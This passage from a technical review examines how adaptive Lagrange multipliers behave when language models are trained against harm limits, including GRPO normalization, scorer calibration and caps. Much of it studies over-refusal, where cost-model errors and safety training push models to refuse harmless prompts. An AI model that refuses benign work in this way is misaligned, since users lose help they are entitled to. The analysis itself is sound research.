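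The algebra also shows that, for simultaneous updates and any two responses, the swings grow when s is greater than β divided by the variance of the cost. The policy's step size cancels out of this condition. With β = 0.1 and costs that have a standard deviation of 3 points, the boundary would be about 0.01, close to the learning rates in Safe RLHF. A multiplier's learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the cost model. The comparison doesn't show that Safe RLHF was unstable, since that method has a different loss and trains on thousands of prompts.

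The policy's step size doesn't affect whether the swings grow, but smaller steps make each cycle longer. A policy that changes slowly may reach the end of its training run before finishing one cycle, which may be part of the reason so few records show repeated oscillation.

### Caps and barriers

Many developers cap the multiplier λ, but a cap alone doesn't keep it steady. Solving for λ exactly after each policy step would make it jump between zero and the cap, which Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call "bang-bang" behavior in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Updating λ in small steps avoids the jumps but makes it lag.

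A cap limits how much penalty can accumulate, so λ has less far to fall once the policy is safe. If the cap is too low, λ can't reach the value needed to enforce the constraint. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the cap by a fixed rule. The researchers tried eight constant multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 on simulated tasks, then chose the largest for which it and every smaller multiplier kept the average return above 75% of its value without any penalty. The resulting caps ranged from 1 to 30. The average multiplier then peaked between 25% and 46% of the cap and slowly declined. This apparently smooth path doesn't rule out oscillation in individual runs, because averaging over many tasks and three seeds would hide oscillations that were out of step with one another.

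A cap also gives no protection if λ never gets near it. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, for example, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) used PPO-Lagrangian to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model to ask users fewer clarifying questions, with λ capped at 10, a step size of 0.1 and 80 training iterations. The original model asked 0.856 questions per task. At that rate, with a budget of zero, λ would have risen by only about 6.8 over the whole run. The policy trained with a budget of zero never met it, possibly because λ was still rising when training stopped.

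Another approach is to drop the running total altogether. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms Lagrange Large Language Models*, use a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side. For a single constraint, it implies a multiplier of

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mu}{\max(-g,\; \mu^2)}$$

where g is again the cost minus the threshold and μ is a setting that shrinks during training. With μ = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1 when the policy is 1 point under the limit and 1 when it is 0.1 under. It reaches 10 when the policy is within 0.01 of the limit, and stays there if the policy goes over. Since λ̂ depends on the current violation and has no memory of earlier ones, it can't remain high after the policy has become safe. There is still some delay, because Dhillon and colleagues estimate g with a moving average.

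A barrier can instead be unstable because, when μ is very small, a tiny change in cost near the limit changes the penalty enormously. Dhillon and colleagues therefore start with a larger μ and reduce it gradually, but they acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to converge for a language model.

In their tests on LLaMA-7B, ten models trained to keep their average response length within a given range all did so, even when the range was only 12.5 tokens wide. Length is easy to measure, though. They also compared the barrier with learned multipliers by training models to meet minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They found the learned multipliers "extremely sensitive" to the learning rate. Models trained with these multipliers overshot the required scores and did slightly worse on the main task, predicting the text of example conversations.

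One would expect this overshoot from a multiplier that stays high for too long, but it did little harm to prediction. For the three pairs of requirements that both methods attempted, the prediction loss was between 0.822 and 0.825 with learned multipliers and between 0.814 and 0.820 with the barrier, while the standard deviation across examples was about 0.3. The learned-multiplier runs replaced the KL penalty with the prediction task, so they aren't a direct test of Safe RLHF.

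### Two runs with the same budget

Repeated training runs may produce different models even when the multiplier settles. Rajput and Vogelstein trained two policies at each of three budgets, changing only the random seed within each pair, and tested them on 417 programming tasks with deliberately damaged descriptions. The constrained quantity was a count of questions, so a poor harm score can't explain the differences between the paired policies.

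| Budget (average questions per task) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.782 | 0.719 |
| 1.0 | 0.859 | 1.072 |

At each of these budgets, one run ended above the limit and the other below it. The excess was within the margin of error at 0.75, but at 1.0 the second run's excess was statistically significant (p = 0.027). The runs also differed in how well their code worked. At a budget of 0.5, one model's programs passed an average of 68.3% of the tests and the other's passed 71.9%, compared with 69.0% for the untrained model.

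The multiplier was fairly stable. At budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, it rose early and then leveled off at a positive value. At 1.0 it was positive in some iterations but didn't stay so, and at higher budgets it remained around zero. This matches the theory, because the original model asked fewer than one question per task, so a budget of 1.0 or more barely constrains it. It also means the penalty did little to stop the run that drifted over budget. Starting from zero, an excess of 0.07 questions adds only 0.007 to λ per iteration.

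Rajput and Vogelstein update λ from each new batch before changing the policy. This alternating order is the stable one in the two-response example. They attribute the variation to small batches instead. Judging by the spread in the test results, the average over each iteration's 32 conversations has a standard error of roughly 0.1 questions, so much of what the multiplier responds to near the limit is noise.

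Choosing among saved copies also adds variation. The researchers tested eight copies from each run on 52 problems and kept the most accurate one that met the budget. With a budget of 0.25, the chosen copy averaged exactly 0.25 questions per problem on that set but 0.417 on the larger test. Picking the best copy can recover a good model from an unsteady run, as Dai and colleagues may have done when they selected the Beaver models. It can also select a copy that met the limit by luck, and researchers can't distinguish the two cases with a small validation set.

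## Controlled experiments with group-relative training (GRPO)

Many comparisons between penalties also changed the labels, the cost model or the training prompts. Two 2026 studies come closer to changing one thing at a time. Both use GRPO, which takes less compute than PPO because it needs no value function. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) added adaptive multipliers to GRPO, and *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) used such multipliers to limit harmful answers. Both found that GRPO's usual way of scaling rewards interferes with the multiplier.

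### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and computes the advantage of response i as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The group's average score, r̄, replaces the value function's prediction. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a similar size in every group, whatever the reward's units. The rest of the update is PPO's clipped objective.

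In Han's experiments, p_i is a scorer's estimate of the probability that response i gives real help with a harmful request. On harmful prompts the basic reward is 1 − p_i, and the penalty subtracts another λp_i. Therefore

$$r_i = 1-(1+\lambda)p_i, \qquad r_i-\bar r = -(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar p), \qquad \mathrm{std}(r) = (1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{std}(p)$$

The factor 1 + λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels:

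$$A_i = -\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\mathrm{std}(p)}$$

Suppose a group of four responses has harm scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Raising λ from 0 to 4 greatly changes the rewards but leaves the standard GRPO advantages the same. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the advantages become five times as large.

| Harm score | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 4 | Standard advantage, either λ | Undivided advantage, λ = 0 | Undivided advantage, λ = 4 |
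|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (two responses) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −3.0 | −1.71 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The cancellation is complete only because the basic reward and the penalty both depend on the same harm score. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately, so under GRPO a higher λ could still change which response in a group ranks highest, but it couldn't make the whole update on a harmful prompt larger relative to updates on other prompts.

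Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same effect in language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed the task, the bonus accounted for most of the difference in reward between attempts, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnified that difference. Advantages reached about 7 to 9 at bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agents' success rate collapsed in all three cases. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of agents without the bonus.

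*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out that the division also changes how much each prompt matters. For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that GRPO weights a small improvement by 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the current success rate. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. In safety training, this would favor prompts that the policy almost always refuses or almost always answers.

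Learned harm scores add another problem. Four nearly identical refusals might score 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013, and GRPO would give them advantages about as large as those in a group with one dangerous answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the group's standard deviation improved results when a learned reward was noisy but made little difference when it was noise-free.

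### Standardizing reward and cost separately

Girgis and colleagues repair the multiplier by standardizing each score before weighting it. With one reward and one cost, their advantage is

$$A_i = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i-\bar C}{\mathrm{std}(C)}$$

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and the two weights add up to one, as they do in Safe RLHF. The multiplier is applied after the division, so it no longer cancels.

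As Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. Suppose a response that breaks a rule has a cost of 1 and any other response has a cost of 0. If one response in a group of eight breaks the rule, its standardized cost is about 2.6. If four break it, each has a standardized cost of 1. The penalty for a violation therefore depends on how rare it is in the group.

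Costs of 0 and 1 also let developers state limits as rates. The average cost is the share of responses that break the rule, so a limit of 0.01 allows 1% of responses to break it. A rate is easier to interpret than a limit of −3 on a learned score. But Girgis and colleagues say it remains unclear how to choose limits that a policy can meet, and they warn that one impossible limit can stall progress on the others.

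None of their tests concerned harmlessness. In a simple grid world, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low more than 1% of the time. When the researchers combined reward and costs before standardizing, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose toward the limits and training was more stable across five seeds.

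They also trained a driving model to obey traffic and collision rules, and trained language models of three sizes to solve school math problems. The table gives the driving model's overall benchmark score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | GRPO, combined before standardizing | GRPO, standardized separately | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, ordinary scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving, recovering from a bad position | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
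| Math accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Math accuracy, 3 billion parameters | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| Math accuracy, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Separate standardization beat the usual order in all five tests, though PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better in two of them. The math runs also show that meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it elsewhere. The three model sizes had to reach accuracies of at least 75%, 90% and 95%, respectively, and all of them did so on the training problems but fell short on the test problems.

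Dropping the division is another possible repair, but the evidence for it is mixed. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model to use software tools correctly and in the right format. Without the division, the model learned to use the tools as well as under standard GRPO but failed to learn the format. Standardizing the two rewards separately worked better for both.

### Han's experiment with two limits

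Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, under two limits, each with its own multiplier. The model could give real help on at most 10% of harmful training prompts and refuse at most 10% of benign ones. Each training prompt was labeled harmful or benign, so the second limit penalized refusals only where an answer was appropriate.

The training set had 120 harmful prompts and 200 benign ones that look risky. Han chose harmful prompts to which the original model gave both harmful and harmless responses, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. Each run lasted 80 steps, with eight prompts per step and four responses per prompt.

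The main scorer was an open model with 4 billion parameters that Han hadn't trained for the task. It read the request and the response, but not the image, and gave a probability for each yes-or-no question, such as whether the response refused. Some runs instead used Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI designed to output such probabilities. A separate language model judged the finished policies on 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 benign prompts that Han had kept out of training.

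### Three places where the multiplier can stop

After each policy step, Han updated the multipliers by the additive rule, with a step size of 0.5 and a cap of 10. The rule compares the limit, ε, with ĝ, a moving average of the scorer's probabilities. Ignoring noise, a multiplier strictly between zero and the cap stops changing only if ĝ equals ε. A multiplier at zero stays there if ĝ is no higher than ε, and one at the cap stays there if ĝ is no lower than ε.

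Write h for the rate that the judge would find and b for the scorer's average error, so that ĝ = h + b. Substituting this into the three conditions gives the rate at each resting place:

| Multiplier at rest | Scorer's average | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Between zero and the cap (interior) | ĝ = ε | h = ε − b |
| Zero | ĝ ≤ ε | h ≤ ε − b |
| At the cap (saturation) | ĝ ≥ ε | h ≥ ε − b |

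A 10% limit on harm effectively becomes 6% if the scorer overstates harm by 4 percentage points, and 14% if it understates harm by the same amount. Larger errors can make the limit impossible to meet or switch the penalty off. Whether this happens doesn't depend on how well the scorer ranks responses.

The open model ranked harmful responses fairly well but badly overestimated refusals. On benign training prompts held out from the calibration, its average refusal probability was 18%, while the rate by the judge's labels was 2%. With this 16-point gap, meeting the 10% refusal limit required a true rate of −6%, which no policy can achieve. An estimate 8 points over the limit adds 0.04 to the multiplier at each step, or about 3.2 over 80 steps. In the first run, the multiplier reached about 2.8, so it was still rising toward its cap when training ended. This needless pressure against refusing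 also weakened the harm limit.

To test the predictions, Han distorted Jev's probabilities in ways that preserved their order. Raising them to the power 0.3 turns 0.1 into 0.50, and cubing them turns 0.1 into 0.001. Han used the distorted scores only for the penalty and the comparison with the limit, and kept the original scores for the basic reward.

| Scores used for the penalty and the limit | Where the harm multiplier ended | Harm, average of three seeds |
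|---|---|---|
| Inflated | At the cap | 7.1% |
| Original | Between zero and the cap | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | Between zero and the cap | 5.8% |
| Deflated | Zero | 12.2% |

The multiplier ended in the predicted state in all three seeds of every version. With deflated scores, the policy was no safer than one trained without a limit, which averaged 11.0% harm.

The harm rates are less clear evidence because the distortions also change the gaps between scores. Inflating scores of 0.1 and 0.8 reduces the gap between them from 0.70 to 0.43, and these runs used undivided advantages, which depend on those gaps. Some of the differences in harm could come from the changed gaps rather than from the wrong average.

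### Calibrating the scorer

Han corrected the averages with a nondecreasing step function that maps each score to the frequency implied by the judge's labels. With about 200 labeled training responses per question, this reduced the average error to around 1 percentage point. Han applied the map to the penalties and limits but kept the original scores in the basic reward. A step function gives many different responses the same score, so using it there too would leave GRPO fewer score differences to compare. In a single-seed test with Jev, harm was 5.7% with the original scores in the basic reward and 7.0% with the mapped scores.

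These are the results with the open scorer, averaged over three seeds:

| Limits | Advantage | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard GRPO | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Uncorrected | Standardized separately | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Calibrated | Standardized separately | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| None | Undivided | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Uncorrected | Undivided | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Calibrated | Undivided | 6.1% | 4.0% |

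With calibrated limits and separate standardization, harm was lower than under standard GRPO in every seed. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, which reflects variation between prompts, was 3.2 to 5.1 points. The reduction was larger on HADES, a set of attacks that hide harmful intent in images, where harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8% even though neither training nor calibration had used the set.

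Even without a limit, the form of the advantage affects harm, which was 8.9% with the division and 13.1% without it. That gap is as large as the one between standard GRPO and the calibrated limits, so an experiment that changed both the advantage and the limit could easily attribute the difference to the wrong change.

Han also combined the calibrated limits with standard GRPO. The harm multiplier rose to 3.2–4.7, but harm was 10.2%, no better than the 8.9% without the limits. This fits the algebra, though the cancellation is exact only for uncorrected scores, and Han reports no run with those. With calibration, a high λ makes the step function dominate the reward, so tied scores may also have hurt the results. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch didn't solve the problem either. Harm was 7.5% with calibrated limits, not significantly below the 8.3% without them. Under this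 method, a higher harm multiplier increases the divisor, which shrinks the updates on benign prompts.

Over-refusal rose as harm fell. Each of the three models answered the same 100 benign prompts, so rates of 1.3%, 2.7% and 4.0% correspond to 4, 8 and 12 refusals out of 300 responses, which is too few to measure the increase precisely. Han's summary reports over-refusal of at most 2%, but that figure also includes 300 other prompts, which the models refused less than 1% of the time.

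Han also tried the much simpler approach of instructing the original model to decline harmful requests. This reduced the harm rate to 5.0%, but the model refused 25 of the 100 benign prompts. With the calibrated limits, the harm rate was about the same, and the model refused roughly a sixth as many benign prompts.

Whether a model's harm rate is under 10% depends partly on how harm is judged. One calibrated model's rate was 7.1% according to the main judge, 12.6% according to a second judge that could see the images, and 8.2% according to an estimate based on a human annotator's labels for 200 responses. The limit applied to training prompts that Han had chosen because the original model's responses to them varied, so meeting it is weak evidence of how often the model will fail on other prompts. Using the main judge's labels for calibration could have favored the calibrated models in that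 judge's tests, but a calibration map based on another model's labels gave a similar harm rate (6.6%, compared with 6.1%).

### A fixed weight taken from an adaptive run

Theory says that a suitable fixed weight, λ*, should work as well as an adaptive multiplier. Dai and colleagues had tested seven widely spaced guesses. Han instead took the fixed weights from an adaptive run with Jev's original scores and undivided advantages, in which the harm multiplier peaked at about 2 and averaged 1.42 over the last 15 steps. Each row of the table is a single run:

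| Harm multiplier | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 4% |
| Adaptive | 7.6% | 3% |
| Fixed at 2 | 8.1% | 5% |
| Fixed at 1.42 | 12.0% | 4% |

The adaptive run's 7.6% matches the earlier average for uncorrected limits with the open scorer by coincidence, as the two experiments are separate. The difference between 8.1% and 7.6% is well within chance (p = 0.56), so a constant penalty could work, as the theory predicts. The adaptive run's advantage was that it found a suitable value, since a developer starting with a fixed weight would have had no particular reason to choose 2.

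The multiplier probably hadn't settled at 1.42, so the failure there may not count against the theory. Over the last 15 steps the scorer's average was 12%, still above the 10% limit, so the update rule was raising λ again.

Han's reward also makes λ behave differently than in Safe RLHF. On a harmful prompt, the basic reward and the penalty both favor the least harmful response, so helpfulness never conflicts with safety. With undivided advantages, λ mainly scales each update toward safety by 1 + λ, relative to the KL penalty and the updates on benign prompts. In a run of only 80 steps, the combined size of these updates may matter more than the final value of λ, and the adaptive run made stronger updates toward safety earlier in training.

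Even so, the difference in total push seems too small to explain the drop in harm from 12.0% to 7.6%, unless the timing matters a great deal. The multiplier averaged about 1.60 over the adaptive run, so the average push was only about 7% stronger than with a fixed 1.42.

Chance is also a plausible explanation for the gap. Over three seeds, the adaptive method produced harm rates of 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%. In the third run, the multiplier averaged 1.33, and harm was only 0.2 points lower than in the matching run without a limit. Han ran each fixed weight once, so the failure at 1.42 could partly reflect an unlucky seed. Several more runs at each weight would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

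A fixed weight that works well with one scorer may not suit another. With the open scorer, a fixed λ of 2 gave 9.7% harm, compared with 7.1% for calibrated adaptive limits. But Han offers that fixed weight as an alternative to calibration, so the two runs probably differ in more than whether λ was fixed.

Changing the limit itself had more predictable effects. With Jev, harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to test harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Under the loosest limit, the multiplier returned to zero and the policy ended up about as harmful as one trained with no limit. Under the tightest limit, the scorer's average was still 9% after 80 steps, and the multiplier was still rising.

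Two studies in other fields also compared fixed and adaptive multipliers with separately standardized scores. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images with reasoning that matched its answers. Fixed multipliers of 1 reduced the share of inconsistent responses from 26.1% to 1.1%, with 66.3% accuracy. Adaptive multipliers left 1.7% inconsistent but raised accuracy to 67.2%. Kancheti and colleagues therefore attribute most of the improvement to separate standardization and a small gain in accuracy to adaptation.

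*SafeDojo* (2026) used the same kind of advantage to train a robot arm to avoid collisions. On one task, the adaptive version completed 48% of attempts without a collision and the fixed version 46%, though the fixed version completed more attempts overall (68% against 60%). The starting value of the adaptive multiplier made a much bigger difference. Collision-free success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The researchers note that training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the effect of the starting value to wear off.

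Short runs can also make it hard to tell methods apart. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared forms of GRPO on math problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, every version was still changing, and the one that consistently beat the standard form did so by a margin no larger than the variation between seeds. Han ran the tightest limit for 120 steps and found that it settled, but doesn't report a longer version of the fixed-weight test.

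The results may not carry over to larger models either. Han also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, but it already met the harm limit, so the calibrated multiplier stayed inactive. The uncorrected limits raised that policy's harm slightly, from 3.7% to 4.7%. The reductions in harm all come from one 2-billion-parameter model, and no other group has yet repeated them.

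## Refusal tests: whether the penalty leads to blanket refusal

In theory, the penalty should not make a policy more cautious once it meets the harm limit. Needless refusals can still appear if the cost model scores harmless answers as harmful, or if training against harmful answers changes how the model responds to harmless prompts that look similar.

### When refusing beats answering

Consider a prompt with two possible responses, an answer and a refusal. Let ΔR be the reward lost by refusing, ΔC the cost saved by refusing, and r the reference model's odds of answering rather than refusing. In the closed-form policy for a given λ, those odds become r · exp((ΔR − λΔC)/β). Refusing is therefore more likely than answering when

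$$\lambda\,\Delta C > \Delta R + \beta \log r$$

If β is 0.1 and the reference model answers 1,000 times as often as it refuses, the last term is only about 0.7. So refusing scores higher than answering roughly when λ times the reduction in cost exceeds the loss in reward. In Safe RLHF the effective β grows with λ, which favors the usual behavior of the reference model, Alpaca-7B, and that model usually answered.

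The penalty can favor refusal even when the answer is harmless. Suppose that explaining how to kill a Linux process has a cost of −1 and refusing has a cost of −3. Both costs are negative, so both responses count as safe, but refusing still lowers the cost by 2 points. If the answer earns 3 points more reward, refusing scores higher overall once λ exceeds 1.5. Peng and colleagues' RePO counts every negative cost as zero, so its penalty would not favor refusal in this case.

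Suppose refusing a harmful request loses 3 points of reward and saves 6 points of cost. The policy starts refusing that request at λ = 0.5, so any λ between 0.5 and 1.5 handles both prompts correctly. But the same λ applies to every prompt. As it rises, prompts switch from answers to refusals in order of reward lost per point of cost saved (ΔR/ΔC), lowest first, and where the harmless prompts fall in that order depends on the cost model's errors.

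### A limit that forces needless refusals

An invented example shows how the cost model's errors on harmless prompts interact with the threshold. Half the prompts are harmful, and the cost model correctly scores complying with them at +1 and refusing them at −1. The other half are harmless, and the cost model scores refusing them at −1 but answering them helpfully at 0, which should also be −1. If the policy refuses all the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones, the average cost is −0.5 − 0.5q.

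| Limit on average cost | Harmless prompts the policy must refuse |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% |
| −0.6 | 20% |
| −0.75 | 50% |
| −0.9 | 80% |

If the scores were correct, the policy could meet all four limits without refusing any harmless prompts. Scoring error causes these refusals, and a stricter limit increases the error's effect.

The multiplier λ can also jump as the limit tightens. Suppose an answer is worth 1 point of reward on harmful prompts and 3 on harmless ones. Ignoring the KL penalty, λ has to be about 0.5 to make the policy refuse harmful requests, since refusing one lowers the harm score by 2 points. Once the limit drops below −0.5, the policy can lower its average harm score further only by refusing harmless prompts, which takes a λ of 3.

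The policy could even learn to refuse harmless prompts before harmful ones. Safe RLHF's annotators rank helpfulness without considering safety, so a detailed harmful answer can earn a high reward. Suppose answering is worth 6 points of reward on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones. Refusing then gives up 3 points of reward per point of cost saved on the harmful prompts, but only 2 on the harmless ones. In this extreme case, with a limit of zero, the best policy would refuse every harmless prompt and answer every harmful one, which satisfies the limit exactly.

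### How the cost model scores harmless answers

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, evaluates the first-round Beaver reward and cost models. Each test item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a model passes if it ranks the better response higher. The better response is an answer for the safe *XSTest* prompts and a refusal for the harmful prompts.

| Prompts | Better response | Beaver reward model | Beaver cost model |
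|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 3.0% | 99.0% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 28.0% | 100.0% |
| *XSTest*, harmful | Refusal | 15.6% | 99.4% |
| *XSTest*, safe | Answer | 78.8% | 35.2% |

On the safe prompts, the cost model ranked the refusal higher about 65% of the time, and the reward model did so about 21% of the time. If the policy had to choose between the two responses in each pair, it would refuse about 21% of the prompts with no penalty and about 65% with an extremely large one. The rankings don't show how fast the refusal rate would rise in between, because that depends on the size of the score differences within the pairs.

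The cost model is meant to rank answers by harm, and refusing to explain how to kill a process is at least as harmless as explaining it, so not every one of these rankings should count as a mistake. The ranking becomes a problem when the gap in cost is large or when the harmless answer gets a cost above zero.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses *XSTest*, to test the zero point of Safe RLHF's cost model. Human reviewers found that Safe RLHF's policy had correctly answered 221 safe prompts and correctly refused 179 harmful ones. The cost model correctly classified only 18 of those answers and 14 of those refusals. If its only fault were scoring helpful answers to alarming questions as harmful, it would have classified the refusals correctly. These results look more like a shift of the whole scale, or a mismatch in how the researchers interpreted it, as did the results of their test on 1,000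 other prompts.

Shifting every score by the same amount can also matter because it effectively changes the limit, as in Han's experiments. In the example above, adding 0.25 to every score would make a limit of −0.5 act like a limit of −0.75, and the share of harmless prompts refused would rise from zero to half.

The study attributes many of the errors to sensitive words. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, and Safe RLHF's cost model rates that response unsafe. The cost model also gives an unsafe rating to a response that calls social engineering dangerous and unethical and refuses to help with it.

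The researchers also offer a structural explanation. Suppose annotators judge two responses safe but consistently rank the second as more harmful. The pairwise and label terms of the cost model's loss then pull the second response's cost in opposite directions. K responses give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so the researchers argue that the pairwise term eventually outweighs the label term as K grows. In their example, the safer response has a cost of −0.9, and with five responses the other's cost ends up at about +0.1.

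However, this doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes the labels of both responses in every comparison. The label terms therefore multiply as fast as the comparisons do. If C₁ is the safer response's cost and C₂ the other's, the two forces balance when

$$\sigma(C_1-C_2)=\sigma(C_2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_2=\tfrac{1}{2}C_1=-0.45$$

The comparison moves the second response's score closer to zero but not across it, so false positives are more likely to come from noisy labels, unfamiliar prompts and reliance on particular words.

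### How often Beaver refuses harmless prompts

These weaknesses didn't make the trained policy refuse everything. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Beaver-7B on the safe prompts in *XSTest* and on OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions containing words that sound harmful. They used GPT-4 to count full and partial refusals, and ran each test with and without a system prompt telling the model to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content.

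| Model | *XSTest* refusals, no system prompt | With system prompt | OKTest refusals, no system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 18.8% | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 44.8% | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.0% | 54.4% | 22.3% | 45.7% |

Beaver refused about as often as Vicuna and far less often than Llama 2's chat model. Llama 2's system prompt nearly tripled its refusals on *XSTest*, so a developer who uses a stern system prompt could easily blame training for refusals that the prompt caused. *OR-Bench* leaves out system prompts for this reason. Its original comparison covers 32 models from families such as Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen, but no Beaver model.

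Human reviewers in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* counted 221 correct answers to the 250 safe prompts in *XSTest*, which leaves at most 29 needless refusals, or about 12%. That rate falls between those that Shi and colleagues measured with and without the system prompt. The fixed-penalty policy did slightly better, with 225 correct answers and 191 correct refusals.

The cost model usually preferred refusals, but the resulting policy rarely refuses. One likely reason is that refusing lost more reward than it saved in weighted cost. The training mix may also have helped, because it included ordinary instructions and prompts unrelated to safety. Beaver also started from a model that answered nearly everything.

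These scores are evidence against blanket refusal, but they can't show what the multiplier contributed, because Shi and colleagues tested neither the starting model, Alpaca-7B, nor a version of Beaver trained with a fixed weight. Han's runs come closer to isolating the effect of a limit, and in those runs over-refusal rose by a few percentage points as harm fell.

### How safety training spreads to harmless prompts

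Even a perfect cost model might not prevent over-refusal, because training a language model on one prompt changes its behavior on others. Two 2026 studies examine how this happens. Both use supervised examples without an adaptive multiplier, so they explain a general side effect of safety training rather than one specific to Lagrangian methods.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced needless refusals to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests to remove the harmful intent, so a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents might become one about how to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the rewritten prompts before safety training, and all of them after training only on harmful requests paired with refusals.

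The effect was weaker for looser paraphrases. When the researchers gave four-fifths of the training weight to harmless examples, the model still refused 71% of the rewritten prompts, but only 45% of paraphrases that dropped details such as the filing cabinet. In a separate experiment, Llama 2's internal representations of the harmless prompts it refused were closer to those of the rewritten prompts than its representations of the harmless prompts it answered were. The model had apparently learned to associate refusal with the topic and phrasing as well as the intent.

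Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe the same kind of spread in terms of gradients. For a harmless prompt x, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the correct helpful response. Let g_refuse and g_help be the gradients of the losses for those two responses, and ḡ the average gradient from harmful prompts. After one small training step of size η on the harmful prompts, m changes by about

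$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is positive when the two directions are similar. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore makes it more likely to refuse the harmless prompt if learning to refuse that prompt would change the network in a similar way. The researchers found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmless prompts that look risky. Gradients from different harmful prompts also resembled one another, so their effects added up instead of canceling.

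The formula suggests that a multiplier could make this worse, because if λ scales up the updates on harmful prompts, it scales up their side effects on harmless prompts by the same factor. Safe RLHF limits the size of those updates by dividing its loss by 1 + λ, but the division also reduces the weight on reward, which would pull the model back toward answering harmless prompts. Nobody has measured this effect with an adaptive multiplier in either study's setting.

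The wording of refusals in the training data also seems to affect how often a model refuses safe requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on a flat refusal with training on an explanation of why the request is harmful. With 256 safety examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 48% of the safe *XSTest* prompts after training on flat refusals and 71% after training on explanations alone. With 1,024 examples, compliance fell to 24% with flat refusals but stayed at 71% with explanations. Both versions complied with no more than 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Training on the refusal and the explanation together was little or no better than training on the flat refusal, so the stock refusal phrase itself seems to cause much of the over-refusal.

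### A second limit on refusals

The most direct remedy within a Lagrangian method is to limit refusals of harmless prompts and give that limit its own multiplier, as Han did. This multiplier rises when the harm penalty makes the model too cautious, so refusing harmless prompts is penalized more heavily. But it can't correct a bad cost model. In the mixed-prompt example, an average-cost limit of −0.6 requires the policy to refuse 20% of the harmless prompts. If a developer also limited those refusals to 10%, the policy couldn't meet both limits, and both multipliers would keep rising, which would at least show the developer that the limits conflict.

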